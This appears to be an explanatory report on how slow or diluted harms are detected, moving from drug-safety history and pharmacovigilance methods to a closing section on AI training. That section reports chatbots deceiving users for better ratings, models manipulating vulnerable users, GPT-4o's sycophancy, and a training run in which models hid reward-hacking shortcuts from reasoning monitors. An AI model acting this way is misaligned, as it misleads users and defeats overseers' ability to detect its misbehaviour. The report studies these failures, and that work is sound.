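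Thalidomide's harm should have been easy to detect. It appeared at birth, about eight months after exposure, when a doctor or midwife was usually present, and the limb defects it caused were otherwise extremely rare. Yet Grünenthal did not withdraw the drug in West Germany until November 1961, about four years after sales began and six times as long as the harm took to appear. By then the drug had injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, counting those not yet born.

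A typical doctor saw at most one or two of these babies, and West Germany had no national register of birth defects that would have revealed the increase. Some doctors suspected a hereditary condition. Mothers had little reason to mention a sleeping pill they had taken months earlier with no apparent harm to themselves. Doctors had reported nerve damage in adults who took the drug for long periods, but sales continued.

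The paediatrician Widukind Lenz finally made the connection by questioning the parents of affected children in and around Hamburg. He warned the company in mid-November 1961, and it withdrew the drug within two weeks. In Australia, the obstetrician William McBride independently came to suspect the drug. Births of affected children in West Germany fell sharply about eight months after the withdrawal, as expected from the fixed delay. Canada kept the drug on sale until March 1962, although the evidence from Germany was already public.

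Most American women avoided thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. Reports of nerve damage were among her reasons. She did not know about the birth defects when she first held up the application, but her caution about nerve damage also protected people from them.

### How long discovery usually takes

Larger studies better show how often regulators learn about serious harms after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, looked at all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 (32%) had at least one postmarket safety event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 safety announcements.

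The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of these medicines had their first event between 2.5 and 6 years after approval. Events were more common among psychiatric medicines, medicines that the FDA had approved on preliminary evidence, and medicines that it had approved close to its own deadline. The link with the deadline might mean that the reviewers had hurried, but it might also mean that the applications were difficult.

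A later warning does not necessarily mean someone made a mistake. The Hospitalist quotes one of the researchers, Joseph Ross, as saying that the announcements show the FDA is doing a good job of following new drugs. A regulator that never looked for late harm would issue no later warnings, so it would look perfect if each warning were counted as a mistake.

Cancer drugs approved on preliminary evidence have had safety actions sooner and more often. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 such drugs from 2011 to 2020. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. This study also counted ordinary additions to a drug's list of warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out, so its percentage is not comparable with theirs. Only six drugs received a new boxed warning.

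*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* summarises an older study that covered a longer period and estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal within 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings came within seven years.

None of these figures directly measures latency, the time a harm takes to develop, because the time to a warning also includes the wait for enough cases to accumulate and for the regulator to decide. The studies also undercount slow harms, because they leave out any warning issued after follow-up ends. Downing and colleagues followed each medicine for about 6 to 16 years. If DES had been one of them, the study would have ended years before anyone discovered the cancers it caused.

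### What explains the wait

The table counts time to detection from the start of regular use or, for fialuridine, from the first 28-day courses in April 1992.

| Medicine | Latency | Distinctiveness of the harm | Background rate | Time to detection | People exposed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fialuridine | 9 to 13 weeks of treatment | Moderate: an unusual combination of symptoms, in people who already had liver disease | Low over a few months | About 14 months | Dozens |
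| Thalidomide | About 8 months | High | Very low | About 4 years | Probably millions, with more than 10,000 children injured |
| Rofecoxib | Disputed: early, or after 18 months | Low | High | About 5 years | More than 80 million |
| DES | Usually 14 to 22 years after birth | High | Almost zero in young women | More than 20 years | An estimated 5 to 10 million in the US |

Latency best explains how long the harms took to detect, but mainly because of DES. Nobody could have discovered the cancers before the daughters of women who took DES grew up, and once a group of cases appeared in Boston, doctors identified the cause within about five years. Latency explains much less about the other medicines. Thalidomide's harm took six times as long to detect as its injuries took to appear, because nobody was collecting the cases. If rofecoxib was harmful from the start, almost all of the five years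 it took to detect the harm was due to the high background rate and to trials that were too small or too short.

The harm's distinctiveness and background rate better explain how much evidence the researchers needed. Eight patients and their controls were enough to implicate DES, while rofecoxib required a randomised trial of 2,586 people. Fialuridine's harm was detected fastest, but its patients were also monitored by far the most closely, with a check-up every week or two. The four cases differ in too many ways for us to separate these influences precisely.

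All four are also cases in which someone found the harm. The hardest harm to find would combine the long delay seen with DES and the high background rate of disease seen with rofecoxib. One example would be a slight increase in a common disease 20 years after exposure. Medical history would contain few examples of such harms even if they happened often.

After researchers linked DES to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it, they kept following the exposed daughters. In 2011, Robert Hoover and colleagues reported that 33% of them had experienced infertility, compared with 16% of similar unexposed women. That is more than 100 extra cases of infertility for every case of the cancer. But infertility is common and has many causes, so without the rare cancer, researchers might never have thought to ask whether these women's mothers had taken DES.

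## How drug surveillance looks for late and diluted harm

Most drug surveillance, like the research on DES and infertility, starts from a suspicion. Norén, Donegan and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*, cite a review of more than 2,400 safety signals from 1986 to 2019. A safety signal is evidence of a possible new side effect strong enough to justify checking. Only 2.9% of the signals rested on statistical studies of populations, and most of those studies tested a suspicion that had arisen elsewhere, for instance in case reports.

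Spontaneous reports depend most on suspicion, because a doctor or patient files one only after suspecting that a medicine caused harm. Analysts searching health records can look for harms that nobody suspects, but they need far more data, and there are few public examples of such a search leading a regulator to act.

### Counting reports

A single report rarely proves that a medicine caused an illness, since patients fall ill for many reasons. Analysts therefore look for medicines whose reports mention a particular illness unusually often, a method called disproportionality analysis.

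Serebruany, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Cancer Signal during Oral Antiplatelet Therapy*, used it to look for a late harm. Some evidence had suggested that long treatment with antiplatelet drugs, which prevent blood clots, promotes cancer. The researchers searched 8.6 million reports in the FDA's database, of which 433,111 mentioned cancer. Their counts for patients who took clopidogrel without another antiplatelet drug give this table:

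| | Cancer | Other problems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopidogrel alone | 2,797 (*a*) | 59,994 (*b*) | 62,791 |
| All other reports | 430,314 (*c*) | 8,111,784 (*d*) | 8,542,098 |

The proportional reporting ratio is the share of the medicine's reports that mention the illness, divided by the same share among all other reports:

(a/(a + b)) / (c/(c + d)) = 4.45% / 5.04% ≈ 0.88

Analysts commonly flag a possible harm when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a chi-squared test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* uses these thresholds. Clopidogrel was far from meeting them.

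This is weak evidence that clopidogrel does not cause cancer. Many of the other reports are about cancer treatments, whose users already have cancer. Cancer is also so common in the database that it would take about 3,900 more reports of cancer on clopidogrel to raise the ratio to 2. By contrast, if an illness accounted for only one report in 10,000, three cases among a new drug's first 1,000 reports would give a ratio of 30.

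A database of reports also doesn't show how many people took the medicine. Fifty reports of heart failure could come from a thousand users or from five million, and an unknown number of other cases go unreported. The ratio doesn't need the number of users because it compares reports with other reports, but this means it measures reporting rather than risk. If a medicine made many people nauseous, the extra reports of nausea would increase *b* and lower the ratio for cancer, even though nobody's risk of cancer had changed.

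People are less likely to report a side effect the longer it takes to appear. Sharrar and Dieck (2013), in *Monitoring product safety in the postmarketing environment*, explain that patients and prescribers may not connect an illness with a medicine taken years earlier. By then the patient may have changed doctors and taken several other medicines.

*Sex- and age-stratified pharmacovigilance of methotrexate-associated adverse events in pediatric leukemia* illustrates how steeply reports can fall over time. Of 944 dated reports, 681 (72%) described problems that began within 30 days of taking methotrexate, and 44 (5%) described problems that began after 360 days. The researchers caution that this drop does not mean the risk fell, because children move on to other phases of treatment, follow-up ends and reporting habits vary.

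Disproportionality analysis is best suited to unusual harms that appear quickly. According to *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, it can detect signals years earlier than reading reports by hand, and EU regulators continuously screen their database with the proportional reporting ratio, then have to check large numbers of alerts manually. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* describes European research in which the choice of formula mattered less than the threshold. A lower threshold detects harms earlier but creates more work.

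### What reported delays reveal

Many reports give the dates when the patient started the medicine and when the illness began. If the medicine had nothing to do with the illness, the delays between these dates should be scattered across the treatment period. A cluster of similar delays is therefore suspicious, and their length can be a clue to the mechanism, since an allergic reaction often takes hours to appear and liver damage often takes weeks.

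Analysts can summarise the timing of onsets by fitting a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve with a shape parameter. A value below 1 means onsets are concentrated early, near 1 means they occur at a steady rate, and above 1 means they become more frequent with time. Delayed harm should produce a value above 1, but people report late illnesses less often, which lowers the value and can make a delayed harm look like an early one.

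Karimi, Star and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Duration of Treatment on Reported Time-to-Onset*, measured how much the length of treatment distorts these delays. They used VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of spontaneous reports, and compared two side effects. Angioedema is a swelling beneath the skin that usually starts within hours of taking the drug responsible. Hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, usually takes weeks. The researchers chose six drugs that patients normally take for three weeks or less and six that they take for three months or more. All twelve can cause both side effects. The table gives the middle value of the six drugs' median delays:

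| | Short treatments | Long treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Angioedema (2,980 reports) | 0.5 days | 8 days |
| Hepatitis (1,159 reports) | 7.5 days | 28 days |

It would have been hard to tell angioedema on a long treatment from hepatitis on a short one by their delays alone. In a separate study that followed patients with liver injury from medicines, the median delay was 42 days. Many cases of hepatitis from a ten-day course of antibiotics would therefore begin after the course had ended, when people are less likely to suspect the drug.

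The long delays for angioedema surprised the researchers, who could not fully explain them. Enalapril, one of the long-term drugs, can cause angioedema after weeks or months by an unusual mechanism. But the longest median delay, 26 days, was for the antidepressant fluoxetine, which has no known mechanism of this kind.

Poor dates also complicate the analysis, especially for slow illnesses. Karimi and colleagues had to discard 41% of hepatitis reports because the dates were missing or looked like estimates, compared with 24% of angioedema reports. A database of reports also doesn't show how many patients were still taking a drug on a given day, so analysts cannot convert the delays into a risk per day. In practice, time-to-onset analysis is informative for delays up to about the length of a typical treatment.

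### Comparing people in health records

Health records include people who took a medicine and stayed well, so they supply the missing denominator, which is the total number of people who took it. They also include illnesses that nobody blamed on a medicine. This makes them attractive for studying common illnesses such as heart attacks, for which an excess of cases matters more than any single case.

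In a cohort study, researchers compare the rate of illness in people who took a medicine with the rate in similar people who did not, or who took a different medicine for the same condition. The comparison group shows the background rate. A cohort study can reveal a harm that takes years to appear, but only if the records cover enough time. *Association between ranitidine use with potential NDMA impurities and risk of cancer* describes a Korean study of a stomach medicine that sometimes contained a probable carcinogen. The researchers allowed for lags of up to six years between exposure and cancer and found no increase in short-term risk. They warned that the follow-up was still too short to settle the question.

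Cohort studies can also mislead if the people who take a medicine differ from those who don't. According to *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1*, observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy did not harm postmenopausal women's hearts, but large randomised trials later found more cardiovascular events among women who took it. One common explanation is that women who chose the therapy were already healthier.

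A case-control study, like the one that linked DES to cancer, compares the past exposure of ill and healthy people, so the background rate of the illness matters less. It suits rare illnesses and can cover a delay of decades if records or memories go back that far. The main risk is choosing controls who don't resemble the population the cases came from.

Self-controlled designs compare each person with themselves at another time. Suppose 100 people each took a medicine for 30 days of a year and had one seizure that year. If 20 of the seizures happened during those 30 days and 80 during the other 335, the daily rate was 2.8 times as high on the medicine as off it. Each person's genes, sex and long-standing habits are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain the difference. Researchers need records only of people who had the illness, but they need exact dates.

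These designs work badly when exposure is long. Someone who takes a tablet every day for twenty years has few unexposed days to compare, and most of those are from when they were younger.

Studies that compare patients' risk during treatment with their own risk at other times also fail when the effect is permanent. Suppose a 30-day course triples the risk of an illness for life, and researchers observe each patient from a year before the course starts until a year after it ends. They would count most of the extra cases as unexposed, because those cases occur after the course, and would estimate that the medicine multiplied the risk by only 1.5. If the extra risk began just after the course ended, the medicine would appear to halve the risk. Researchers could instead compare only with the time before treatment, but then they would have to rule out ageing and changes in medical care as explanations.

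*Methods for drug safety signal detection* (Coste, Wong and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 101 original studies of such methods, 25 of which tested how well the methods perform. The usual test uses pairs of a drug and an illness, some with an established link and some with none. The score, called the area under the curve, is the chance that a method ranks a random linked pair above a random unlinked one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

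In the seven studies that compared methods over a wide range of pairs, average scores ran from 0.47, for a simple cohort, to 0.81, for a self-controlled cohort. Self-controlled designs generally did better than case-control studies and disproportionality analysis. A cohort that compared new users of two drugs and adjusted for many patient characteristics had the highest score in two studies, so careful adjustment may matter as much as the design. Results also depended on the data. In one project, each method's score for the same pairs varied by 20% to 30% between American databases.

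These scores are weak evidence of how well the methods detect slow harm, because the sets of test pairs mostly left it out. Coste and colleagues conclude that it is unclear which method, if any, is best for long-term side effects. They cite one study suggesting that self-controlled designs may detect slow harm if the effect is strong, but that study included no harmless pairs, so it could not estimate how often false alarms would occur. Only one of the 101 studies examined how soon a method would have raised the alarm.

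Searches for unknown harms have been less impressive than the tests. In a European pilot that Norén and colleagues describe, researchers searched British general practice records and got about 500 statistical signals. They dismissed more than 400 on first review and investigated some of the rest. They found some delayed diagnoses and some prescriptions that doctors should not have written, but no new side effects. In another European project, health records produced a higher rate of false positives than spontaneous reports did.

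### Testing again as data arrive

Analysts can repeat a test every week or month as new records come in. This shortens the delay between the evidence becoming strong enough and someone noticing it.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a drug is harmless, ten evenly spaced tests on accumulating data, each at 5% significance, produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time.

The maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) is a common remedy. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, analysts decide in advance how many times they will look at the data and what overall rate of false alarms they will accept, then calculate a threshold from these. At each look, they find the level of excess risk that best fits the data and calculate how much better it fits than no excess risk. They raise the alarm if the improvement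 exceeds the threshold.

Looking at the data repeatedly requires a stricter standard at each look. With ten looks and the same cut-off every time, analysts need to use a significance level of about 1% instead of 5%. In the earlier heart attack example, they might have to study roughly 212,000 people in each group instead of 163,000. But they may be able to stop much earlier, especially if the harm is larger than they assumed.

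Tests of MaxSPRT have given conflicting results. In *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, Suling and Pigeot (2012) describe a trial using six years of records from about eight million insured Americans. MaxSPRT detected the known harms of four out of five drugs, including rofecoxib, and raised no alarm for two harmless comparisons. But Coste and colleagues report that in a larger 2011 evaluation, MaxSPRT and a related method scored between 0.23 and 0.38, which is worse than guessing. This may be because analysts designed these methods to monitor a specific suspicion, whereas the evaluation judged how well they ranked many drug-outcome pairs.

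Changes in record-keeping can also mislead a repeated test. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American network that tests vaccine data weekly, tried out its system on two types of whooping cough vaccine. Earlier studies had led the researchers to expect more seizures after the older type, but the first analysis found fewer, as *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* recounts. Recorded seizure rates had changed strongly over time, most likely because the network had become better at collecting data. Late corrections to the data are also a problem, because most sequential methods assume that data already tested will not change, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*.

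The FDA's Sentinel System now includes software for repeated testing, but it mostly uses insurance claims to answer specific questions. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with industry, lists 784 analyses completed since 2016. These contributed to 12 drug label changes and one withdrawal, among other decisions.

Sentinel is very large but does not follow most people for long. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) reports 1.3 billion person-years of data from 371 million patient identifiers, an average of about three and a half years per identifier. Someone who changes insurer may appear under more than one identifier. A harm that took ten years to develop would fall outside most of these records.

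This may be why cancer is largely missing from the finished work. When the FDA approved 11 drugs, it assigned 26 serious risks to Sentinel for study. By the end of 2024 Sentinel had finished with 16 of them, and none was a cancer. Four of the ten unfinished studies concern lymphoma or kidney cancer.

Sentinel can also search for harms that nobody has suspected. Its TreeScan software arranges diagnoses in a tree, from broad groups down to specific conditions, and looks for branches that are unusually common after people start a drug, correcting for the number of branches tested. In 2022 the FDA tried this on three drugs, including the diabetes drug semaglutide, but left out cancer and problems in pregnancy. Most of the alerts matched known side effects or the patients' existing conditions, and none led to action. The search has since become routine. The FDA investigated two later alerts and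 closed both after a preliminary review. The search may have found nothing new because clinical trials had already identified the main side effects that appear soon after starting these drugs, or because it misses some harms, and eight products are too few to tell which.

### Registries and compulsory follow-up

A registry enrols people when they receive a treatment and then follows them, so nobody has to find the exposed patients years later. It can record more detail than insurance claims data, but it usually covers fewer patients and often lacks a proper comparison group.

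In 2019, an interim report from a registry of pregnant women who had taken modafinil or armodafinil, two drugs for excessive sleepiness, indicated that heart defects were more common in their babies than in babies in a regional programme in Atlanta. The comparison was weak because the numbers were small and the two groups of mothers may have differed in other ways. Two larger Sentinel analyses later found no association with heart defects.

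The FDA calls for 15 years of follow-up for some gene therapies. These treatments use a virus to insert a gene into a patient's cells, and the inserted gene can land beside a gene that controls cell growth and cause cancer. In early trials for an inherited immune deficiency, several children developed leukaemia between two and six years after treatment.

CAR-T therapy carries the same theoretical risk. Doctors take immune cells called T cells from a patient with a blood cancer, insert a gene that makes the cells attack the cancer, and return them to the patient. The FDA approved the first such treatment in 2017 and required the manufacturer to follow patients for 15 years. In November 2023 the agency announced that it was investigating new T-cell cancers in treated patients, and in January 2024 it asked for a boxed warning on all CAR-T products then on sale. By the end of 2023 it knew of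 22 cases, after more than 27,000 doses in the United States.

That is about one known case per 1,200 doses, so a registry of 1,000 patients might well have contained none. Where the FDA had enough information, the cancers had appeared within two years of treatment. This doesn't rule out later cancers, because no patient treated with an approved product can complete 15 years of follow-up before 2032.

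The investigators had an unusual advantage in tracing the cause because the inserted gene can physically link a cancer to the treatment, which insurance records cannot do. Laboratories found the gene in the cancer cells of the first three cases they sequenced. Its presence doesn't prove that the gene caused the cancer, and these patients had often had chemotherapy, which can also cause cancer. But it makes a connection much more plausible than timing alone would.

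Patients also drop out during long follow-up. If 5% left each year, fewer than half would remain after 15 years. If those who became ill were more likely to leave, the registry would underestimate the harm.

### Early markers

A leading indicator can give a warning before the harm appears, as blood counts do for patients taking clozapine. Clozapine treats schizophrenia that has not responded to other drugs, but it can destroy the white blood cells that fight bacteria, leaving the patient open to fatal infection. Regular counts can reveal the loss in time for the doctor to stop the drug.

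In the first five years of compulsory counts in the United States, from 1990 to 1994, 382 of about 99,500 patients lost nearly all of these cells, and 12 died. Earlier experience with the drug suggested that about 1,000 would have lost them and about 150 would have died. The comparison is imperfect, because the expected figures did not come from a control group and the treatment of infections may have improved. But it is clear how the counts help, since they measure the damage directly while it is often still reversible.

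Requiring tests for even a useful marker can make a drug harder to get. According to the Sentinel Operations Center, FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 in 2024 that clozapine could be used safely without the rules requiring proof of each blood count. The FDA abolished the rules in 2025, expecting this to improve access to the drug, but it still recommends the counts.

Doctors in the 1980s relied on a misleading marker, extra heartbeats, when treating patients after a heart attack. Patients who have many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the beats. A randomised trial then gave about 1,500 such patients either a placebo or one of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, after first checking that the drugs suppressed the extra beats. Although the drugs improved the marker, patients taking them died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo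 over about ten months (63 of 755 compared with 26 of 743).

Extra heartbeats did predict death in untreated patients, but the drugs also harmed the heart in a way the marker did not measure. Any leading indicator can have this problem, because even if it predicts harm under one treatment, a new treatment may cause the same harm by a different route. The liver enzymes in the fialuridine trial were even more misleading, because investigators read a rise as a sign of success.

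### What all the methods need

The delay that a method can handle depends mostly on its data:

| Method | Data needed | Delay it can handle | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproportionality analysis | Reports from people who suspect a drug | Usually weeks or months | Nobody connects a late or common illness with the drug |
| Time-to-onset analysis | Reports with exact dates | About the length of treatment | Reporting drops when treatment ends |
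| Cohort study | Records of users and similar non-users | As long as the records last | The groups differ in other ways |
| Case-control study | Past exposure of ill and healthy people | Decades, if old records survive | Unsuitable controls, or nearly everyone exposed |
| Self-controlled design | Exact dates for people who fell ill | Short, for temporary effects | Long exposure or a permanent effect |
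| Repeated testing | A steady flow of comparable records | Same as the study design it uses | Changes in how people record illness |
| Registry | Enrolment at treatment and long follow-up | 15 years or more | Too few patients, or too many who leave |
| Leading indicator | A marker already shown to predict the harm | Potentially any | The treatment causes harm by another route |

All of these methods depend on knowing who took the drug. Insurance records show what a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether the patient took it, and they often omit drugs given in hospital, as Suling and Pigeot point out. If many supposed users never took a drug, its harm will look smaller than it is.

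Someone also has to record the outcome, and an illness leaves no insurance claim if the patient never sees a doctor about it. A presentation by the Sentinel System (2024) cites a review of 330 safety concerns that the FDA considered studying with Sentinel's core system between 2016 and 2021. The FDA judged the system insufficient for 197 of them, and a key reason was a lack of clinical detail. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* adds that insurance claims may lack good information on other causes of illness.

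Researchers then need an unexposed comparison, which can be other people, the same people at another time, or a published background rate. Finding one becomes harder as a product spreads, because the few people who avoid it are likely to be unusual in other ways.

Finally, the product has to stay the same, or researchers have to know which version each person received. The FDA began investigating the blood pressure drug valsartan in 2018 because of impurities that may cause cancer. Insurance records list the drug but not the batch. If one user in ten took contaminated tablets that doubled the risk of a cancer, the risk among all users would rise by only 10%. Researchers would need roughly 100 times as many people to detect that increase as they would if they could identify who took the contaminated tablets. Harm from an AI system would be diluted in the same way if only one of its many versions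 were harmful and nobody had recorded who used which.

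## Training experiments: AI systems that learn from immediate approval

Unlike a tablet, whose contents stay the same when patients complain, an AI model can change in response to people's ratings. Those ratings may favour answers that please people at the time but serve them badly later. One way to measure the damage is to train two copies of a model, one on ratings that people give immediately and the other on hindsight feedback, which people give after seeing how the advice turned out.

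### Rating advice before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needs something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, and either picks one of three products or buys nothing. Only the chatbot can see the product descriptions, so the customer has to ask about them. Some descriptions leave out a feature, so the honest answer is sometimes "I don't know."

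The researchers scored each decision by its "true utility" to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that fails the requirement scores −1. If the product meets the requirement, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable product costs $1,000 scores 0.67.

During training, a larger language model played the customers. With immediate feedback, the simulated customer talked to the chatbot, made a choice, and compared the service with that in another conversation before learning anything more about the product. With hindsight feedback, the customer found out whether the product met the requirement before comparing the service. The researchers call training with hindsight feedback reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They collected 10,000 training comparisons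 for each task.

The table shows their shopping results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023. They trained one version with a separate reward model and another directly on the comparisons. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

| Training | Feedback | Simulated satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| With a reward model | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
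| Directly on comparisons | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Directly on comparisons | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The chatbots trained on immediate feedback got almost perfect ratings but left their customers much worse off than buying nothing would have. In one example, such a chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback correctly told the customer that none did. As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. The restaurant and course chatbots followed the same pattern.

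Liang and colleagues then tested two trained shopping chatbots, both versions of the slightly newer model Llama-3-8B, on 200 people. They gave each person a requirement and randomly assigned 100 people to each chatbot. After deciding whether to buy, people rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

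| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings favored the harmful chatbot over the helpful one by 0.05, a difference well within chance. If the difference were real, a developer would need about 6,200 immediate ratings of each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and would then choose the harmful one. About 25 hindsight ratings of each would be enough to identify the better chatbot.

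Immediate ratings were sometimes informative. Among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to make better decisions. There was no significant correlation among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback. Training a model to raise a rating may therefore make that rating much less useful.

### Why the outcome makes a difference

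A rater who hasn't seen the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot can influence the prediction. Liang and colleagues express this by comparing a foresight value with a hindsight value. In simplified form, both are an average of how well things would go for the user, *U*, across the possible states of the world, *s*:

V = Σ q(s) × U(s)

For the foresight value, *q(s)* is the probability the user assigns to each state after talking to the chatbot. For the hindsight value, *q(s)* comes from a model of the world that is not given the conversation.

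Suppose the chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, and the customer is 95% sure that it does. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. The lie therefore earns a higher reward than the truth when the chatbot is trained on foresight, but a lower one when it is trained on hindsight.

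The model of the world doesn't have to be very accurate, because the chatbot cannot increase its reward by changing that model's mistakes. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, true utility after training with a reward model was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when a model ten times its size simulated them.

Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings based on a simulation come arbitrarily close to ratings based on the whole future if the simulation is long enough. The proof assumes that later events count for less, so it offers only limited reassurance about slow harm.

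### How far the result reaches

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about slow harm is that its outcomes were available immediately. A model could simulate them just by checking whether a television had a certain feature, but nobody can look up whether a year of a chatbot's company will leave someone lonelier. The people in the study also learned the outcome within the same session, so the experiment shows what happens when raters lack information that already exists, but not what happens when the information takes months to emerge.

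The models were small and are now old, and all the training feedback came from simulated customers. The researchers gave the 200 people their requirements. These people saw answers written in advance for only ten shopping scenarios, so they provide less independent evidence than 200 separate conversations would. Still, the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback did consistently better across those scenarios, and by large margins.

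The benefits may extend a little beyond shopping. The researchers gave standard tests to versions of Llama-3-8B that they had trained only on the shopping task. Training on hindsight feedback improved the average score on a group of tests for making things up from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback left it almost unchanged at 0.43. On a different test of question answering, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after training on immediate feedback but was 0.58 after training on hindsight feedback.

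No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment, or tried it with a leading model or with outcomes that take months. Researchers at Google DeepMind have disputed the remedy but not the finding.

### Immediate approval in a real product

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users, is a real case in which immediate approval probably misdirected training. It is harder to interpret than an experiment because the update combined a reward for thumbs-up clicks with changes to the model's use of memory and newer data. OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem, but it has not said how much of the flattery came from each change.

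The test on users before launch was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI compared the models by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people preferred, and patterns of use. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks would probably do well on the first measure even if its answers had become less honest.

The doubts came from experienced model designers who talked to each new model before launch. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in the new model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was already researching emotional reliance, but that research did not yet affect launch decisions. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

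OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the old version after deciding to do so. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and might let volunteers try some models earlier.

These changes should help with faults that an attentive person can spot in a conversation. But OpenAI also admitted in its first statement, quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". None of the changes it later described commits it to following users for longer.

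Williams and Carroll (2024) produced a more extreme version of the problem five months before the update, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users in several practical settings, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

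Training can produce diffuse harm in this way without anyone intending it. By the rule of three, someone who read the conversations of 150 random users would have a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable user. 150 users isn't many, but the reader would have to recognise the manipulation, because the vulnerable user would have rated it well. An average over all users would hardly change. The experiment used models from 2024 and simulated users, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real products.

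### Correcting only what is visible

OpenAI could correct the flattery because people could see it, but in a training run at Google, a correction made a fault harder to see. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour such as shortcuts, in which the model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning.

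Words about shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common over the same period, according to the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it took silently would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted the words would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

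Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. However, the run was small and was not part of any model Google released.

Delay did not cause this failure. The shortcuts, the reasoning and the penalty all occurred during training, and the penalty targeted what the model wrote about shortcuts instead of the shortcuts themselves. The result still matters for slow harm because a model's reasoning could warn of such harm before it appears, and training against a warning sign can make it useless. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

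Even when training penalises only a model's final answers, its reasoning may stop revealing that it cheated. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy experiments in which researchers penalised models for admitting in their final answers that they had cheated. The models then stopped mentioning it in their written reasoning (also called chain of thought, or CoT) too.

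### When the overseer gets tired

All these methods take the quality of people's feedback as given. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using AI agents makes that feedback worse. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, often asking the user to approve its plans and actions. After enough requests, the user gets tired and starts approving them without much thought. If the developer treats those approvals as evidence of success and trains on them, the agent becomes more likely to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. People then examine its work even less closely, so the next round of feedback is worse.

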